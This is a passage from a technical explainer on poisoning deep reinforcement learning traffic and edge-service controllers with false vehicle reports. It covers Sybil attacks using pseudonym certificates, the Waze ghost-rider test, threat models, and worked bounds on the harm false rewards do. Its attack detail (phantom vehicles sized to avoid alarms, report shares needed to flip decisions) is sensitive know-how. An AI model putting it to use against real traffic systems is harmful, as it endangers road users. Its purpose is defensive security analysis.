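# Data poisoning of deep reinforcement learning in vehicular networks, and why standard machine-learning defences transfer poorly

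## Learning controllers in vehicular networks, and what poisoning means

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error, using rewards received over time instead of labelled examples. Engineers have proposed using it to decide when a traffic light should change, which roadside computer should run a service that passing cars need, and how vehicles should share radio spectrum. In many of these designs, vehicles supply the data that the neural network learns from. Data poisoning means corrupting the data or updates that a model learns from, so anyone who can falsify the vehicles' data has a way to influence what the controller does later.

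### The network and three jobs for a learning agent

A vehicular network, or Internet of Vehicles (IoV), consists of vehicles, roadside units and edge servers that exchange data. A roadside unit is a radio fixed to a pole, gantry or signal cabinet. An edge server is a computer that serves nearby vehicles from at or near a base station or roadside unit, because a round trip to a distant data centre takes too long for many driving tasks. *Intelligent Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (Uddin, Zhang and Sakr, 2025), a survey of deep reinforcement learning in this setting, describes two kinds of link, vehicle-to-vehicle and vehicle-to-infrastructure, which run over short-range radio made for cars or over 4G and 5G. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework in Internet of Vehicles* (Talpur and Gurusamy, 2021) divides the network into three layers, with vehicles at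 the bottom, edge servers in the middle and the cloud on top. Its learning agent is in the edge layer and takes its data from the vehicle layer, where the paper also places the attacker.

Traffic-signal control has the most literature. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) give a typical formulation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. The state (what the agent is told about the situation) is the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current phase has been green. The action is the next pair of compatible phases, out of eight. The reward (the score the agent receives after acting) is minus the total delay of all vehicles on the approaches, with each delay divided by a maximum of 300 seconds. They assume that the vehicle counts come from connected vehicles or from video detection. These sources are very different for an attacker,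 because connected vehicles report their own positions, while video detection doesn't rely on vehicles' reports.

In service placement, the agent decides which edge server should host which service as the cars that use it move across the city. Task offloading, where a vehicle hands a computation to a nearby server, is closely related. In Talpur and Gurusamy's service placement design, the state is a list of requests, each with a vehicle's identity, the service it requests, its location and the time. The action assigns services to servers. The reward is the average delay that vehicles report, so a lower reward is better, contrary to the usual convention. This design depends more on truthful reports from vehicles than the signal controller does, because the reward itself comes from their messages.

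Radio resource allocation means deciding which vehicle transmits on which channel, when, and at what power. The state might include channel measurements and interference levels, and the reward might count the messages that arrive in time. Uddin and colleagues mention that researchers have used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in a shared environment, for problems including network access and transmit power control.

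### How the agent learns

The common formal frame is the Markov decision process. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ): a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step t the agent observes a state, acts, receives a reward r_t and lands in a new state. It is trained to maximise the expected discounted return:

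G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor sets how much future outcomes count. Kwesiga and colleagues use 0.99, so a delay one hundred decisions ahead counts about 37% as much as a delay now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Road traffic fits this imperfectly because, as Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Traffic-R1*, it is only partially observable. The agent relies on its sensor readings and the messages it receives, so a false report changes its information about the road without changing the road itself.

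The policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, the classic method, estimates the Q of the best policy by repeating one update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the agent's current estimate for giving the main street a green light is −20, in units of delay penalty. It gives the green light, receives a reward of −4, and reaches a state whose best action it values at −15. With γ = 0.9, the target is −4 + 0.9 × (−15) = −17.5. This is 2.5 higher than the current estimate, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises by 0.25 to −19.75.

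Only the −4 in that target is measured. The remaining −13.5 is the agent's own estimate for the next state. Training towards a target that includes such an estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn before an episode ends, but it also lets an error in one value spread to the values of the states that lead to it.

A city has far too many traffic states for a table of Q values, so DRL replaces the table with a neural network. Each update then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between target and estimate, averaged over a batch of past experience. Many agents draw these batches at random from a replay memory, which stores records of the form (state, action, reward, next state). Random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive moments of traffic, and repeated sampling gets more use out of data that is hard to collect. This reuse also means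 that a false record can take part in many updates before newer data displaces it.

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. After gathering some experience, it compares what followed each action with what a second network, the critic, had predicted. The update makes an action more probable in that state if the outcome beat the prediction, and less probable if it fell short. Kwesiga and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular version that removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than about 20% from its old value in one round of training. This restrains how far a single bad batch can push the policy, but not in which direction. The reward is used both in the comparison and in the critic's bootstrapped training target, which is built partly from the critic's own predictions. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from data its current policy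 has just gathered, so a false record normally drops out after one round, though its effect on the weights remains.

The last component is exploration. An agent cannot learn how good an action is without trying it, so during training it sometimes takes actions that look inferior. At a real junction, each such trial delays drivers, which is one reason nearly everyone trains in a simulator.

### Poisoning a dataset and poisoning an agent

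A supervised learner, by contrast, trains on a fixed set of examples labelled with the right answers. For example, the makers of a junction camera might train it on 10,000 labelled pictures to tell buses from lorries, so that buses get priority. An attacker with access to the files could change the label on 500 pictures of buses to "lorry" without altering the pictures themselves. This is label flipping, which Talpur and Gurusamy list among the common poisoning attacks on vehicular applications. If the attack works, the trained model mistakes some buses for lorries, and those buses don't get priority.

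The defender of that camera has three advantages. The dataset doesn't change during inspection, a person can check each label against its picture, and removing the 500 bad examples leaves the other 9,500 unchanged.

None of this carries over cleanly to an agent. The reward is the closest thing it has to a label, but there is no correct answer to compare it with. The −4 was the delay reported after one action in one state of traffic, and nobody can rerun that minute to check it. The agent's actions also affect the data it collects next. An agent that has learned from a false reward may choose a different phase, which produces different queues, which honest vehicles then report truthfully. Deleting the false record later does not recover the experience the agent would otherwise have had.

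Poisoning also differs from run-time attacks (also called evasion), which corrupt the inputs of a model whose weights are no longer changing. Demontis and colleagues distinguish the two by what the attacker can do. An attacker who can modify what the agent learns mounts a training-time attack, and one who can act only against an already trained agent mounts a test-time attack. In practice, if the controller returns to its earlier behaviour once the false messages stop and the queues clear, the attack was a run-time one. If it keeps making bad decisions from genuine data, its weights have changed.

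The distinction blurs when an agent keeps learning after deployment. Talpur and Gurusamy illustrate their attack with five vehicles that use one service, three of which suffer long delays. The attacker has taken over the identities of those three and reports short delays in their name. This is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker appears as several vehicles. The agent therefore leaves the service where it is, and the three vehicles go on waiting. The same reports also serve as rewards and enter the replay memory from which the critic trains, so they harm the agent's learning as well as its immediate decision. A defence that protects only the immediate decision, for example by overriding an implausible action, leaves the false reports in the replay memory.

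A common arrangement between continuous learning and frozen weights is for a controller to run with fixed weights for a month and then be retrained on the data it logged. A false report received during that month is a run-time attack when it arrives, and it becomes poisoning when the controller is retrained on it. Anyone protecting such a system should therefore find out early whether data recorded in service is ever used to train the controller or any other model it relies on.

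### How far these controllers have reached real roads

*The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to deployment, said that nobody had ever deployed a signal controller based on reinforcement learning. *GuideLight* said the same in July 2024. There are now a few exceptions, but they look rather different from the agent described above.

The largest well-documented deployment sets speed limits rather than controlling traffic signals. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe 67 controllers that have operated along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville since March 8, 2024. Every 30 seconds, each controller picks a limit between 30 and 70 mph based on the speed and occupancy measured by nearby roadside radar and the limit its downstream neighbour is about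 to post. The system made about 35 million decisions in six months. Fixed rules correct its output where necessary, for instance so that posted limits never fall by more than 10 mph from one gantry to the next. The headline figure is that the learned policy acts without correction up to 98% of the time, but this excludes gantries with a lower legal maximum. Across all gantries, the figure is 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Zhang and colleagues also report a 26% lower crash rate, based on a before-and-after comparison they call preliminary.

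The best example for traffic signals is Traffic-R1, a language model of 3 billion parameters that Zou and colleagues tuned with reinforcement learning and deployed at ten junctions in a Chinese city, serving over 55,000 drivers a day. In a six-week trial that alternated weekly with manual control, the average queue in the weekday evening peak fell from 34.5 to 31.3. According to the appendix, regulation and safety rules make fully online control infeasible, so for routine traffic the model drafts a timing plan for the next day, and human experts approve it. The model adjusts signals live only during incidents and under supervision. This is a more limited role than the abstract suggests, which describes the model as managing signals in production.

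Neither system learns on the road from vehicles' reports. The team trained the Interstate 24 policy in a traffic simulator and deployed it directly on the freeway, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in the earlier paper *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*. Both systems read roadside sensors (radar in Nashville, cameras and radar in China), which someone with only a car and a radio cannot easily impersonate. False readings could still mislead either system at run time, but to poison it, an attacker would have to tamper with the simulator, the software releases or a later retraining. Traffic-R1 has one more vulnerability, because its daily plan relies on a traffic forecast from a separate supervised model trained on 30 days of historical traffic data. Corrupted sensor history could poison that forecast without changing the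 language model's weights.

A traffic signal labelled "AI-controlled" does not necessarily use a learned policy. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) describes a controller, in service since August 2025, that cut time spent at one intersection by about 30%. It runs live traffic simulations up to ten times a second and picks the best of the allowable signal plans, a method that does not require a learned policy.

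The rest of the evidence on signals comes mostly from simulation. At a hypothetical intersection, Kwesiga and colleagues cut average delay by 11–32% across movements compared with well-tuned conventional control, but in March 2026 they still listed several obstacles to field use. Their model trained on a single demand pattern did worse when demand changed substantially, even without an attack. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) calls its controller suitable for real-world deployment, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one simulated intersection.

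Researchers mostly use simulators even to study how much performance a policy loses when it leaves the simulator. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulated environment and ran them in a second, deliberately altered one that stood in for the real world. They separately altered sensing, the execution of actions, traffic dynamics and the objective, on ten networks modelled on real places. Performance fell in all four cases. They then tried 18 remedies. In every case except the execution of actions, a remedy that helped on one network could fail on another. When sensors failed, even the best remedy sometimes left the controller performing worse than it did with no remedy. Because random faults and ordinary mismatches caused these losses, a drop in performance after deployment is weak evidence of poisoning on its own. A defence that copes with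 such faults has also not been tested against an attacker who chooses which detectors give false readings.

The evidence for service placement is further from real-world conditions. Talpur and Gurusamy's 2021 experiment used the recorded journeys of 500 San Francisco taxis, but simulated the service requests, the edge servers and the attack. Four years later, Uddin and colleagues still treated coordination between agents and generalisation under high mobility as open problems for offloading.

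## Finding who can alter the data the agent learns from

Roadside radar and the delay reports in Talpur and Gurusamy's design are open to different attackers, so an assessment starts by listing every input to learning and the people and machines that can write to it. The easiest way to make the list is to take one training record (state, action, reward, next state) and trace each value back to its source.

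| Input | Party trusted | Access an attacker needs | Part of learning affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reports from vehicles | Vehicle owners, makers of the on-board units, certificate issuers | Control of one enrolled on-board unit, or its keys | The state and next state in each record, and so the bootstrapped part of the target |
| State readings from roadside sensors | The road authority and its contractors | Physical or network access to a sensor or signal cabinet | The state and next state, as above |
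| Reward reports | The vehicles, if they report delay; otherwise the operator's own software | An on-board unit in the first case, the operator's server in the second | The measured part of the target |
| Logged data, including replay memory | Staff and software with write access to storage | A storage account, or a false live report that the system accepted and stored | Any field of any record, in every later round of training |
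| Simulator data | Whoever supplies the road model, the demand figures and the simulator | Write access to those files, or influence over the traffic counts behind them | The whole policy, before it reaches the road |
| Updates from other agents | The operators of those agents and of the server that combines their updates | Control of one participating agent | The network's weights, with no record to inspect |

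The last row applies to federated reinforcement learning (FRL), in which several agents train locally and send model updates, not raw data, to a server that combines them.

An agent's state and reward can come from the same source. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq, 2020) describes signal control in which each approaching vehicle sends its position and arrival time. The number of vehicles gives the queue in each lane, and the arrival times give the delay. If a controller uses queues as its state and delay as its reward, one phantom car alters both. A vehicle cannot alter other values, such as how long the current phase has been green, because they come from the controller itself.

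The log is less trustworthy than people usually assume, because it can contain false live reports. Once stored, a false report looks like the operator's own data, and strict access control protects it along with the genuine records. Roadside equipment isn't automatically safe either. Al Mallah and colleagues say that the protocols in traffic cabinets lack effective encryption and authentication.

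### What a valid signature proves

Vehicles sign their messages with credentials, which are cryptographic certificates that a trusted authority issues. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the design then leading in the United States. A car broadcasts its time, position, speed and path history up to ten times a second, and signs each message with a private key that the designers assume is in secure hardware. The receiver checks the signature against the car's certificate, and the certificate against a chain of issuing authorities.

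A successful check shows that someone with an enrolled device's key signed the message and that nobody changed it on the way. It doesn't show that the car was where the message puts it, because the position comes from hardware and software inside the vehicle, and a compromised unit can put a valid signature on a false position. Brecht and colleagues list authenticated but bogus messages among the attacks their system has to counter. They leave this to misbehaviour detection and revocation, and describe the detection algorithms as ongoing work.

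The risk assessment behind this design covered applications that warn drivers but excluded traffic management. The main concern was that drivers would switch off the radio after too many false warnings. Drivers can check a warning by looking at the road, but a signal controller that relies on messages alone has no way to check them, so a city that feeds these messages to a learning agent needs its own assessment.

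Certificates also have to protect privacy, because a car that signed everything with one permanent certificate would be easy to follow. Cars therefore use pseudonyms, which are certificates without real-world identifiers, and change them often, for example every five minutes. The design splits the work of issuing certificates between organisations, so at least two would have to collude to track a device. Europe also relies on short-lived pseudonyms for routine messages, according to ISO/TC 204's *EU CCMS Security Policy*. The details of changing pseudonyms are still being studied, and the second release of ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on pseudonym change management* came out in March 2025.

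Giving each car a new certificate for every five minutes would require 105,120 a year, and more than 95% of them would go unused because most cars are parked most of the time. Brecht and colleagues instead propose at least 20 certificates per week, all valid at once, or about 1,040 a year. They acknowledge that this lets someone who compromises a single device masquerade as several.

### One attacker, many vehicles

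In a Sybil attack, one device poses as several vehicles. Suppose 24 vehicles in a network of 500 have compromised units, and each unit uses all 20 of its certificates at once. The 24 units then appear as 480 vehicles, alongside 476 honest ones. Fewer than 5% of the devices supply more than half of the apparent traffic, and every message has a valid signature.

The usual remedy, as *SECMACE* (2017) explains, is to issue pseudonyms whose lifetimes don't overlap and to fit vehicles with hardware that signs under only one of them at a time. But where several authorities issue pseudonyms, a compromised vehicle could ask each of them for a set, as *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) points out. The US design includes a registration authority to prevent a device from getting more than one set per period, but the device still has the 20 certificates in that set. According to *Security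 and Privacy in Vehicular Social Networks* (2020), the hardware assumption also fails if phones contribute reports. That survey describes a scheme that prevents a vehicle from getting sets from several issuers by requiring it to first obtain an anonymous, single-use ticket that works with only one.

Tracing the false vehicles afterwards is hard, mostly because vehicles keep moving. Suppose a roadside unit receives messages from cars within 300 metres. A car passing at 50 km/h stays in range for about 43 seconds and sends at most 430 messages. In the five minutes between pseudonym changes it drives about 4 km, so units further along its route may receive its messages under another name. Talpur and Gurusamy blame the weakness of existing Sybil defences in mobile networks on this lack of history, and Al Mallah and colleagues add that constant changes in the network violate the assumptions behind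 most detection schemes. Pseudonyms make tracing harder still, because the protection that stops a stalker from linking a driver's messages also applies to an attacker's. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) treats the ease of Sybil attacks as the main way a credential system constrains detection.

Revocation helps only in part. When the authority revokes a device, receivers can recognise and reject all its remaining certificates, but to protect privacy the mechanism does not reveal those the device used before it started misbehaving. An operator cleaning a training log can therefore trace the device's records only from that point on, and only if the log kept the certificate data. If the authority dates the misbehaviour too late, false records from before that date stay in the log.

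### Evidence from a deployed service

Waze, a navigation app, estimates traffic from its users' phones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested Waze with "ghost riders", software that imitated phones in moving cars. The study describes no deep reinforcement learning, and Waze relied on user accounts rather than vehicle certificates, but the test is still useful evidence because it attacked a live service with tens of millions of users.

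One slow ghost rider was enough to make a traffic jam appear on the map on roads without real users. This worked on all 18 roads in a follow-up test across five US states and British Columbia. In another test, the team ran 1,000 ghost riders along a secluded Texas highway from one server with one IP address. The jam appeared after five minutes and stayed for the rest of the hour. Waze automatically reroutes drivers when a detour looks faster, so a false jam can also divert real drivers.

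Wang and colleagues inferred from their measurements that Waze gave extra weight to the speed reported by the majority of cars. If one car falsely reports 10 mph and four report 65, their formula gives about 63 mph, while a plain average would give 54, so the weighting protects well against a single liar. But if three cars falsely report 10 mph and two report 65, the formula gives about 19 mph and the plain average 32. The weighting then amplifies the false reports, which is why an attacker gains so much from being able to easily create fake identities.

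To avoid affecting anyone, the team chose remote roads in the early hours of the morning and stopped when a real user came near. In the test where slow cars outweighed fast ones for 50 minutes, the fast cars were virtual as well, so the study doesn't show how many ghost riders it would take to outweigh a city's rush-hour traffic. In 2016, after these tests, Waze began to require text-message verification before showing details of nearby users, though the researchers got past this with a temporary number.

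False accident reports on Waze also appeared on Google Maps without verification, but false traffic jams did not. A city that buys traffic data from an aggregator should therefore list the aggregator's contributors in its table, as well as the aggregator.

As a defence, Wang and colleagues proposed making phones prove that they had met. The server has one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi, and a nearby phone reports the code back. In driving tests at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time within 80 metres. Over time the meetings form a graph, in which ghost riders stand out as a group because they connect to real users only through the few physical phones the attacker owns. Simulations supported the idea, but it needs accounts that last long enough to collect meetings, and a vehicle that changes pseudonym every few minutes has no such account.

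### Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written description of the attacker the system must withstand. Demontis and colleagues organise theirs by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. For a controller that learns from reports, the capabilities should include a corruption budget, which limits how much the attacker can corrupt, such as the share of vehicles, the number of time steps or the size of the change.

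The attacker's goal determines what an assessor should measure. An attacker may want congestion everywhere, but Demontis and colleagues also describe an attack in which colluding vehicles duplicate their presence to shorten their own journeys. Those drivers don't need to disrupt traffic overall, so average delay across the junction might barely change, and an assessor who watches only the average could miss the attack.

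An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, which covers everything including the network's weights, to black-box, which covers only inputs and outputs. Demontis and colleagues call full knowledge unrealistic in practice but useful for finding the worst case. If a strong white-box attack fails, that is reassuring about weaker attackers with the same budget, but its success is little evidence of what a driver who can only watch the lights change could do. An attacker without access to the real agent can train a surrogate to stand in for it and prepare the attack on that.

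A usable entry for a signal controller might look like this:

- **Goal:** longer green lights for one company's vans on one approach.
- **Knowledge:** the junction layout and months of watching the signals, but not the weights or the reward formula.
- **Budget:** five vans, each with up to 20 identities, active for two hours on each of the 20 weekdays in a four-week log. That is 40 of 672 hours, or 6% of the logged time.
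- **Limits on a false report:** it must follow the message format, carry a valid signature, and describe a car that could physically be there.

The attacker's budget is better stated in devices than in identities, because devices are what the attacker has to buy or break into. The budget should also include time, because an attack using the same five vans would be quite different against an agent retrained on the whole log than against one that learns only from the latest hour.

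### Corruption that an attacker could actually cause

Let H be the honest messages, F the false ones, C the readings that the attacker can't alter, and φ the software that turns messages and readings into a state. The agent should receive s = φ(H, C), but under attack it receives ŝ = φ(H ∪ F, C). A corrupted state is realisable if some set F within the attacker's budget produces it.

A lane 150 metres long holds 20 queued cars if each takes up 7.5 metres. If eight real cars are waiting, phantoms can raise the count to as many as 20, but they can't lower it below eight. To do that, the attacker would have to stop a real car from transmitting, by jamming it or taking over its unit. This is a separate capability and should be listed separately in the threat model. Al Mallah and colleagues similarly keep the number of fake vehicles within the lane's capacity to avoid raising an alarm, and let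 the attacker spread them over several junctions for the same reason. A phantom also needs a believable path as well as a believable position, since a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres between messages.

Many published attacks use a different budget, taken from work on image classifiers, that allows any corrupted state within a small distance ε of the true one. With ε = 2 cars, the test includes a queue of 6, which phantoms can't produce, and a queue of 7.4, which can't exist. It leaves out a queue of 15, which phantoms can easily produce. A controller that passes such a test may still be vulnerable to a feasible attack.

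Another assumption to check is that the attacker has direct access to the reward. In one attack that Demontis and colleagues review, the adversary occasionally flips the reward's sign when the environment reaches a chosen state. Kwesiga and colleagues' reward is minus the total delay, so it can never be above zero, and a simple range check would catch a flipped value. Flipping the sign would also require access to the server, because adding a phantom car to change the computed delay usually changes the vehicle count too. In Talpur and Gurusamy's design, vehicles report the delay itself, and a false report only has to fall within the valid range. They assume that the attacker can work out this range, which seems reasonable for someone who uses the service.

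Talpur and Gurusamy's other assumptions are much more demanding. They assume that between 10% and 50% of 500 vehicles are under attack, with stolen identities that pass every security check. Under a credential system like the American one, the attacker would need the private keys of up to 250 vehicles, not just their identity numbers. They also note that the theft stays hidden if the real vehicles are temporarily off the network, so the attacker may have to keep them off it. A single flaw in a popular on-board unit could make a compromise on this scale possible. Without such a flaw, the 50% case is better treated as a stress test than as a forecast, and the lower percentages are more useful to a defender.

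Al Mallah and colleagues describe a more plausible attacker. It has to control an on-board unit, know the junction's layout and watch the traffic long enough to pick the right moment, and the last two require little more than patience. However, they consider a central trusted authority unlikely to be feasible for vehicles, and the credential systems are designed to provide one. An assessor whose city uses such a system should rerun the attack with the number of identities each device can actually hold.

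## Estimating the harm from false rewards

A threat model specifies how many false reports an attacker can send. The harm those reports do depends on how the agent learns from them, because an error of a few milliseconds in the reward can become a much larger error in the agent's estimate of a value.

### From a false reward to a wrong decision

In the earlier example, a reward of −4 raised the signal controller's estimate for giving the main street a green light from −20 to −19.75. If its estimate for giving the side street a green light is −19.6, the side street is still the preferred choice. But if false delay reports change the reward from −4 to −1, the main street's estimate rises to −19.45 instead, and the main street becomes the preferred choice.

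In supervised learning, a false label mostly harms the model's answers for that example and others like it. In reinforcement learning, a false reward causes an error that also affects the agent in other states.

The target for any action that leads to this state includes 0.9 times the best value available in it. That value should be −19.6 but is now −19.45, so the target is too high by 0.135. Earlier states pick up progressively smaller errors. Q-learning passes an error back only through the action that has the highest estimated value, so the error would not have spread if the false reward had left the main street's estimate below −19.6.

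The wrong choice also changes which data the agent collects next. The agent learns a lot about long queues on the side street and nothing about what would have happened if it had cleared them earlier.

A single false reward has little effect. Here it moved one estimate by 0.3, and later accurate records would move it back. Serious harm usually takes many false rewards that shift estimates in the same direction.

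### How large the error can become

Suppose every reward the agent receives is too high by the same amount e. The return then becomes

(r_t + e) + γ(r_(t+1) + e) + γ²(r_(t+2) + e) + … = G_t + e(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G_t + e/(1 − γ)

because the powers of γ add up to 1/(1 − γ). If the errors vary but none is larger than e in either direction, no policy's value can shift by more than e/(1 − γ), so the value of the best policy can't either. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 10. With the 0.99 that Kwesiga and colleagues use for their signal controller, it is 100.

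A supervised model that predicts the reward itself has no such multiplier, so if all its training labels are too high by e, its predictions are also too high by e.

The agent's error builds up gradually because each round of bootstrapping adds one more discounted step of error. If every estimate moves all the way to its target in each round, the error after n rounds is e(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is 6.5e after ten rounds and about 9e after 22. With γ = 0.99, the error takes about 230 rounds to reach 90% of its limit. Real agents move only part of the way to each target, so their error builds up more slowly. An attacker who can send false reports for only an hour may therefore do much less harm than the bound allows.

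False rewards do harm when the errors differ between actions. If every reward is too high by the same amount e, every value rises equally and the agent makes the same choices as before, however large e is. If rewards can be wrong by up to e in either direction, the worst case is that one action's value is too high by e/(1 − γ) and another's is too low by as much. The errors can then reverse the ranking of two actions whose true values differ by up to 2e/(1 − γ).

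The form of the reward affects how errors add up. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, reward their controller for the fall in waiting time and queue length since the previous decision, with the queue divided by 40. They compute this from the simulator's true state, so false reports can't change it. If a city computed the queue part from vehicles' messages instead, 20 phantom cars would lower the reward by 0.5 once, when they appeared, and raise it by 0.5 when they disappeared. If the reward were minus the scaled queue, they would lower it by 0.5 at every decision, for a discounted total of 50 if they never left and γ = 0.99. Rewarding the change doesn't fully protect the controller, because an attacker can still make phantoms appear after one action and vanish after another.

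### A worked example: a service that should move

For example, a service might run on a badly chosen edge server, where vehicles wait 24 ms per step. On a better server they would wait 10 ms. Moving the service adds a one-time penalty of 60 ms, and vehicles still wait 24 ms during the step in which it moves. The agent minimises the discounted sum of waiting times and moving penalties, with γ = 0.9.

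- Moving now costs 60 + 24 + 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 174.
- Staying forever costs 24/(1 − 0.9) = 240.

The agent should move the service. If a share p of the vehicles report 6 ms instead of 24 ms while the service is badly placed, the average reported delay falls to 24 − 18p. Moving then appears to cost 174 − 18p, because the false reports affect only one step of that plan. Staying appears to cost 240 − 180p, because they affect every step. The two are equal when 66 = 162p, so the agent stops moving the service once p exceeds about 0.41. The true cost is then 240 instead of 174, or 38% more.

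At that threshold, the average report is still 16.7 ms, compared with 10 ms for the better server. The agent stays because the apparent saving of 6.7 ms per step no longer outweighs the penalty for moving.

Suppose the false share is one half, so that the average report is 15 ms. The estimated discounted total is 165 ms for moving soon and 15 + 0.9 × 165 = 163.5 ms for staying one more step and then moving, so staying looks slightly better. The agent now values the state at 163.5 ms, and the next target for staying is 15 + 0.9 × 163.5 = 162.15 ms. With bootstrapping, each new target contains the previous error, so the estimate keeps falling towards 150 ms and the apparent advantage of staying grows from 1.5 ms towards 15 ms.

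By comparison, a supervised model trained on the same reports to predict the delay at each server predicts about 16.7 ms instead of 24 ms when 41% of reports are false. The error is large, but the model still ranks the servers correctly, and would do so until p passed 0.78. Deleting the false reports and retraining also removes the error. However, an operator who put the model's predictions into the same sum of future costs would make the agent's mistake at the same 41%, because the multiplier comes from adding up future costs, which the agent does by bootstrapping.

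An attacker could also falsify the reports sent after a move, so that a share p of vehicles report 28 ms from the better server instead of 10 ms.

| False reports | Apparent cost of moving | Apparent cost of staying | Share needed to stop the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 240 | |
| 6 ms instead of 24 on the bad server | 174 − 18p | 240 − 180p | 0.41 |
| 28 ms instead of 10 on the better server | 174 + 162p | 240 | 0.41 |
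| Both | 174 + 144p | 240 − 180p | 0.20 |

An attacker needs the same share of vehicles to falsify only the bad server's reports as to falsify only the better server's, but the effects last for different lengths of time. Suppose p is one half and the attack then stops. If the false reports made the bad server look good, the agent stays there and starts receiving the true 24 ms. With full updates, its estimate for staying climbs from 150 to 159 and then to 167.1, which is above the 165 it has stored for moving, so it moves. A small learning rate and old records in the replay memory would slow this down, but the agent still collects the evidence it needs to correct its estimate.

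If the false reports made the better server look bad, the agent has learned a cost of 255 for moving to it. The agent stays on the worse server, where honest reports lead it to correctly estimate the cost of staying at 240, but nothing it observes there corrects its estimate for moving. The error lasts until exploration places the service on the better server for long enough to revise that estimate, which may never happen if the agent has stopped exploring. An operator who only watches for recovery after an attack can therefore miss this longer-lasting damage.

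### The service placement experiment

Talpur and Gurusamy tested the effect of falsely low delay reports in 2021. They simulated a 10 by 10 km area of San Francisco with 500 vehicles, six base stations and eight services whose maximum permitted delays ranged from 14 to 28 ms. The attacker replaced the true delays of 10% to 50% of the vehicles with values between 3 and 9 ms. In one version the attacker chose vehicles using any service, and in another only vehicles using services 1 to 4. The results are averages of five runs.

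Without an attack, the agent computed a new placement 87 times on average over the experiment. This number fell as the share of falsified vehicles grew, and at 50% it was 1 when the attacker chose vehicles using any service and 2 when the attacker selected services. The agent had almost stopped acting, so services stayed where they were as the taxis drove away.

For vehicles whose identities the attacker had stolen, delay rose by up to 30% for a few services in the unselective version of the attack, and by up to 90% in the selective version. The load also became less even across the servers, which leaves less room for later demand.

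The difference between 30% and 90% probably arises because the false reports were concentrated on services 1 to 4. Talpur and Gurusamy assigned services to vehicles at random with equal probability, so about half the vehicles would use those four. If the percentages count all 500 vehicles, then at 50% nearly every report about those services was false. An assessor should therefore work out the attacker's share of the reports about one service or junction, because a small share of the whole network can be a majority there.

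The attack paper doesn't define the critic's training target or give a discount factor. It also uses delay as the reward while having the agent choose the action with the highest value, which taken literally would favour long delays. *DRLD-SP* (Talpur and Gurusamy, 2021) describes the framework that the attack paper reuses, and its definition of the target resolves this problem. The target is the standard deviation of two numbers, the service's maximum permitted delay and the average reported delay, or zero if that average exceeds the limit. The standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the difference between them, so shorter delays give higher targets. Suppose a service has a limit of 20 ms and a true average delay of 24 ms. Honest reports give a target of zero. If half the vehicles report 6 ms, the average falls to 15 ms and the target becomes positive, so the agent scores a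 failing placement as acceptable.

This target contains no estimate for the next state, and the replay memory stores only the state, action and reward, so the critic specified in *DRLD-SP* evaluates one step at a time and doesn't bootstrap. The attack study kept the earlier network design and optimisation algorithm, so it probably kept the target too. If so, its results show how false rewards affect an agent's evaluation of a single step, but provide no evidence about how errors accumulate over many steps.

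In this design, the critic trains on 100 records every five time steps, so each record, false or not, is used in 20 updates on average. But none of the attack study's five measures shows whether the agent recovered after the false reports stopped, so the results don't distinguish lasting damage to the weights from deception that ends with the attack. The same researchers have since proposed a detector for such reports. The experiment remains the most direct evidence on rewards that vehicles report, and it is good evidence that an agent trained on them can fail badly, but its percentages are a poor guide to what would happen to an agent that plans ahead.

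### How large the false rewards must be

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows when an attacker can make an agent that bootstraps follow a target policy. The agent uses Q-learning with a table of values, and the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ in either direction.

They proved that the agent's estimates eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true optimal values, whatever errors the attacker chooses. In the proof, two copies of the agent learn from the same experience, but one always receives the true reward plus Δ and the other the true reward minus Δ. A higher reward or a higher current estimate never lowers the result of an update, so the poisoned agent's estimates always lie between those of the two copies. The copies' estimates settle at the true optimal values plus and minus Δ/(1 − γ).

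Three thresholds follow from their analysis:

- **Δ₁** is (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best action in any state. If Δ is below it, the agent eventually learns the best policy despite the attack.
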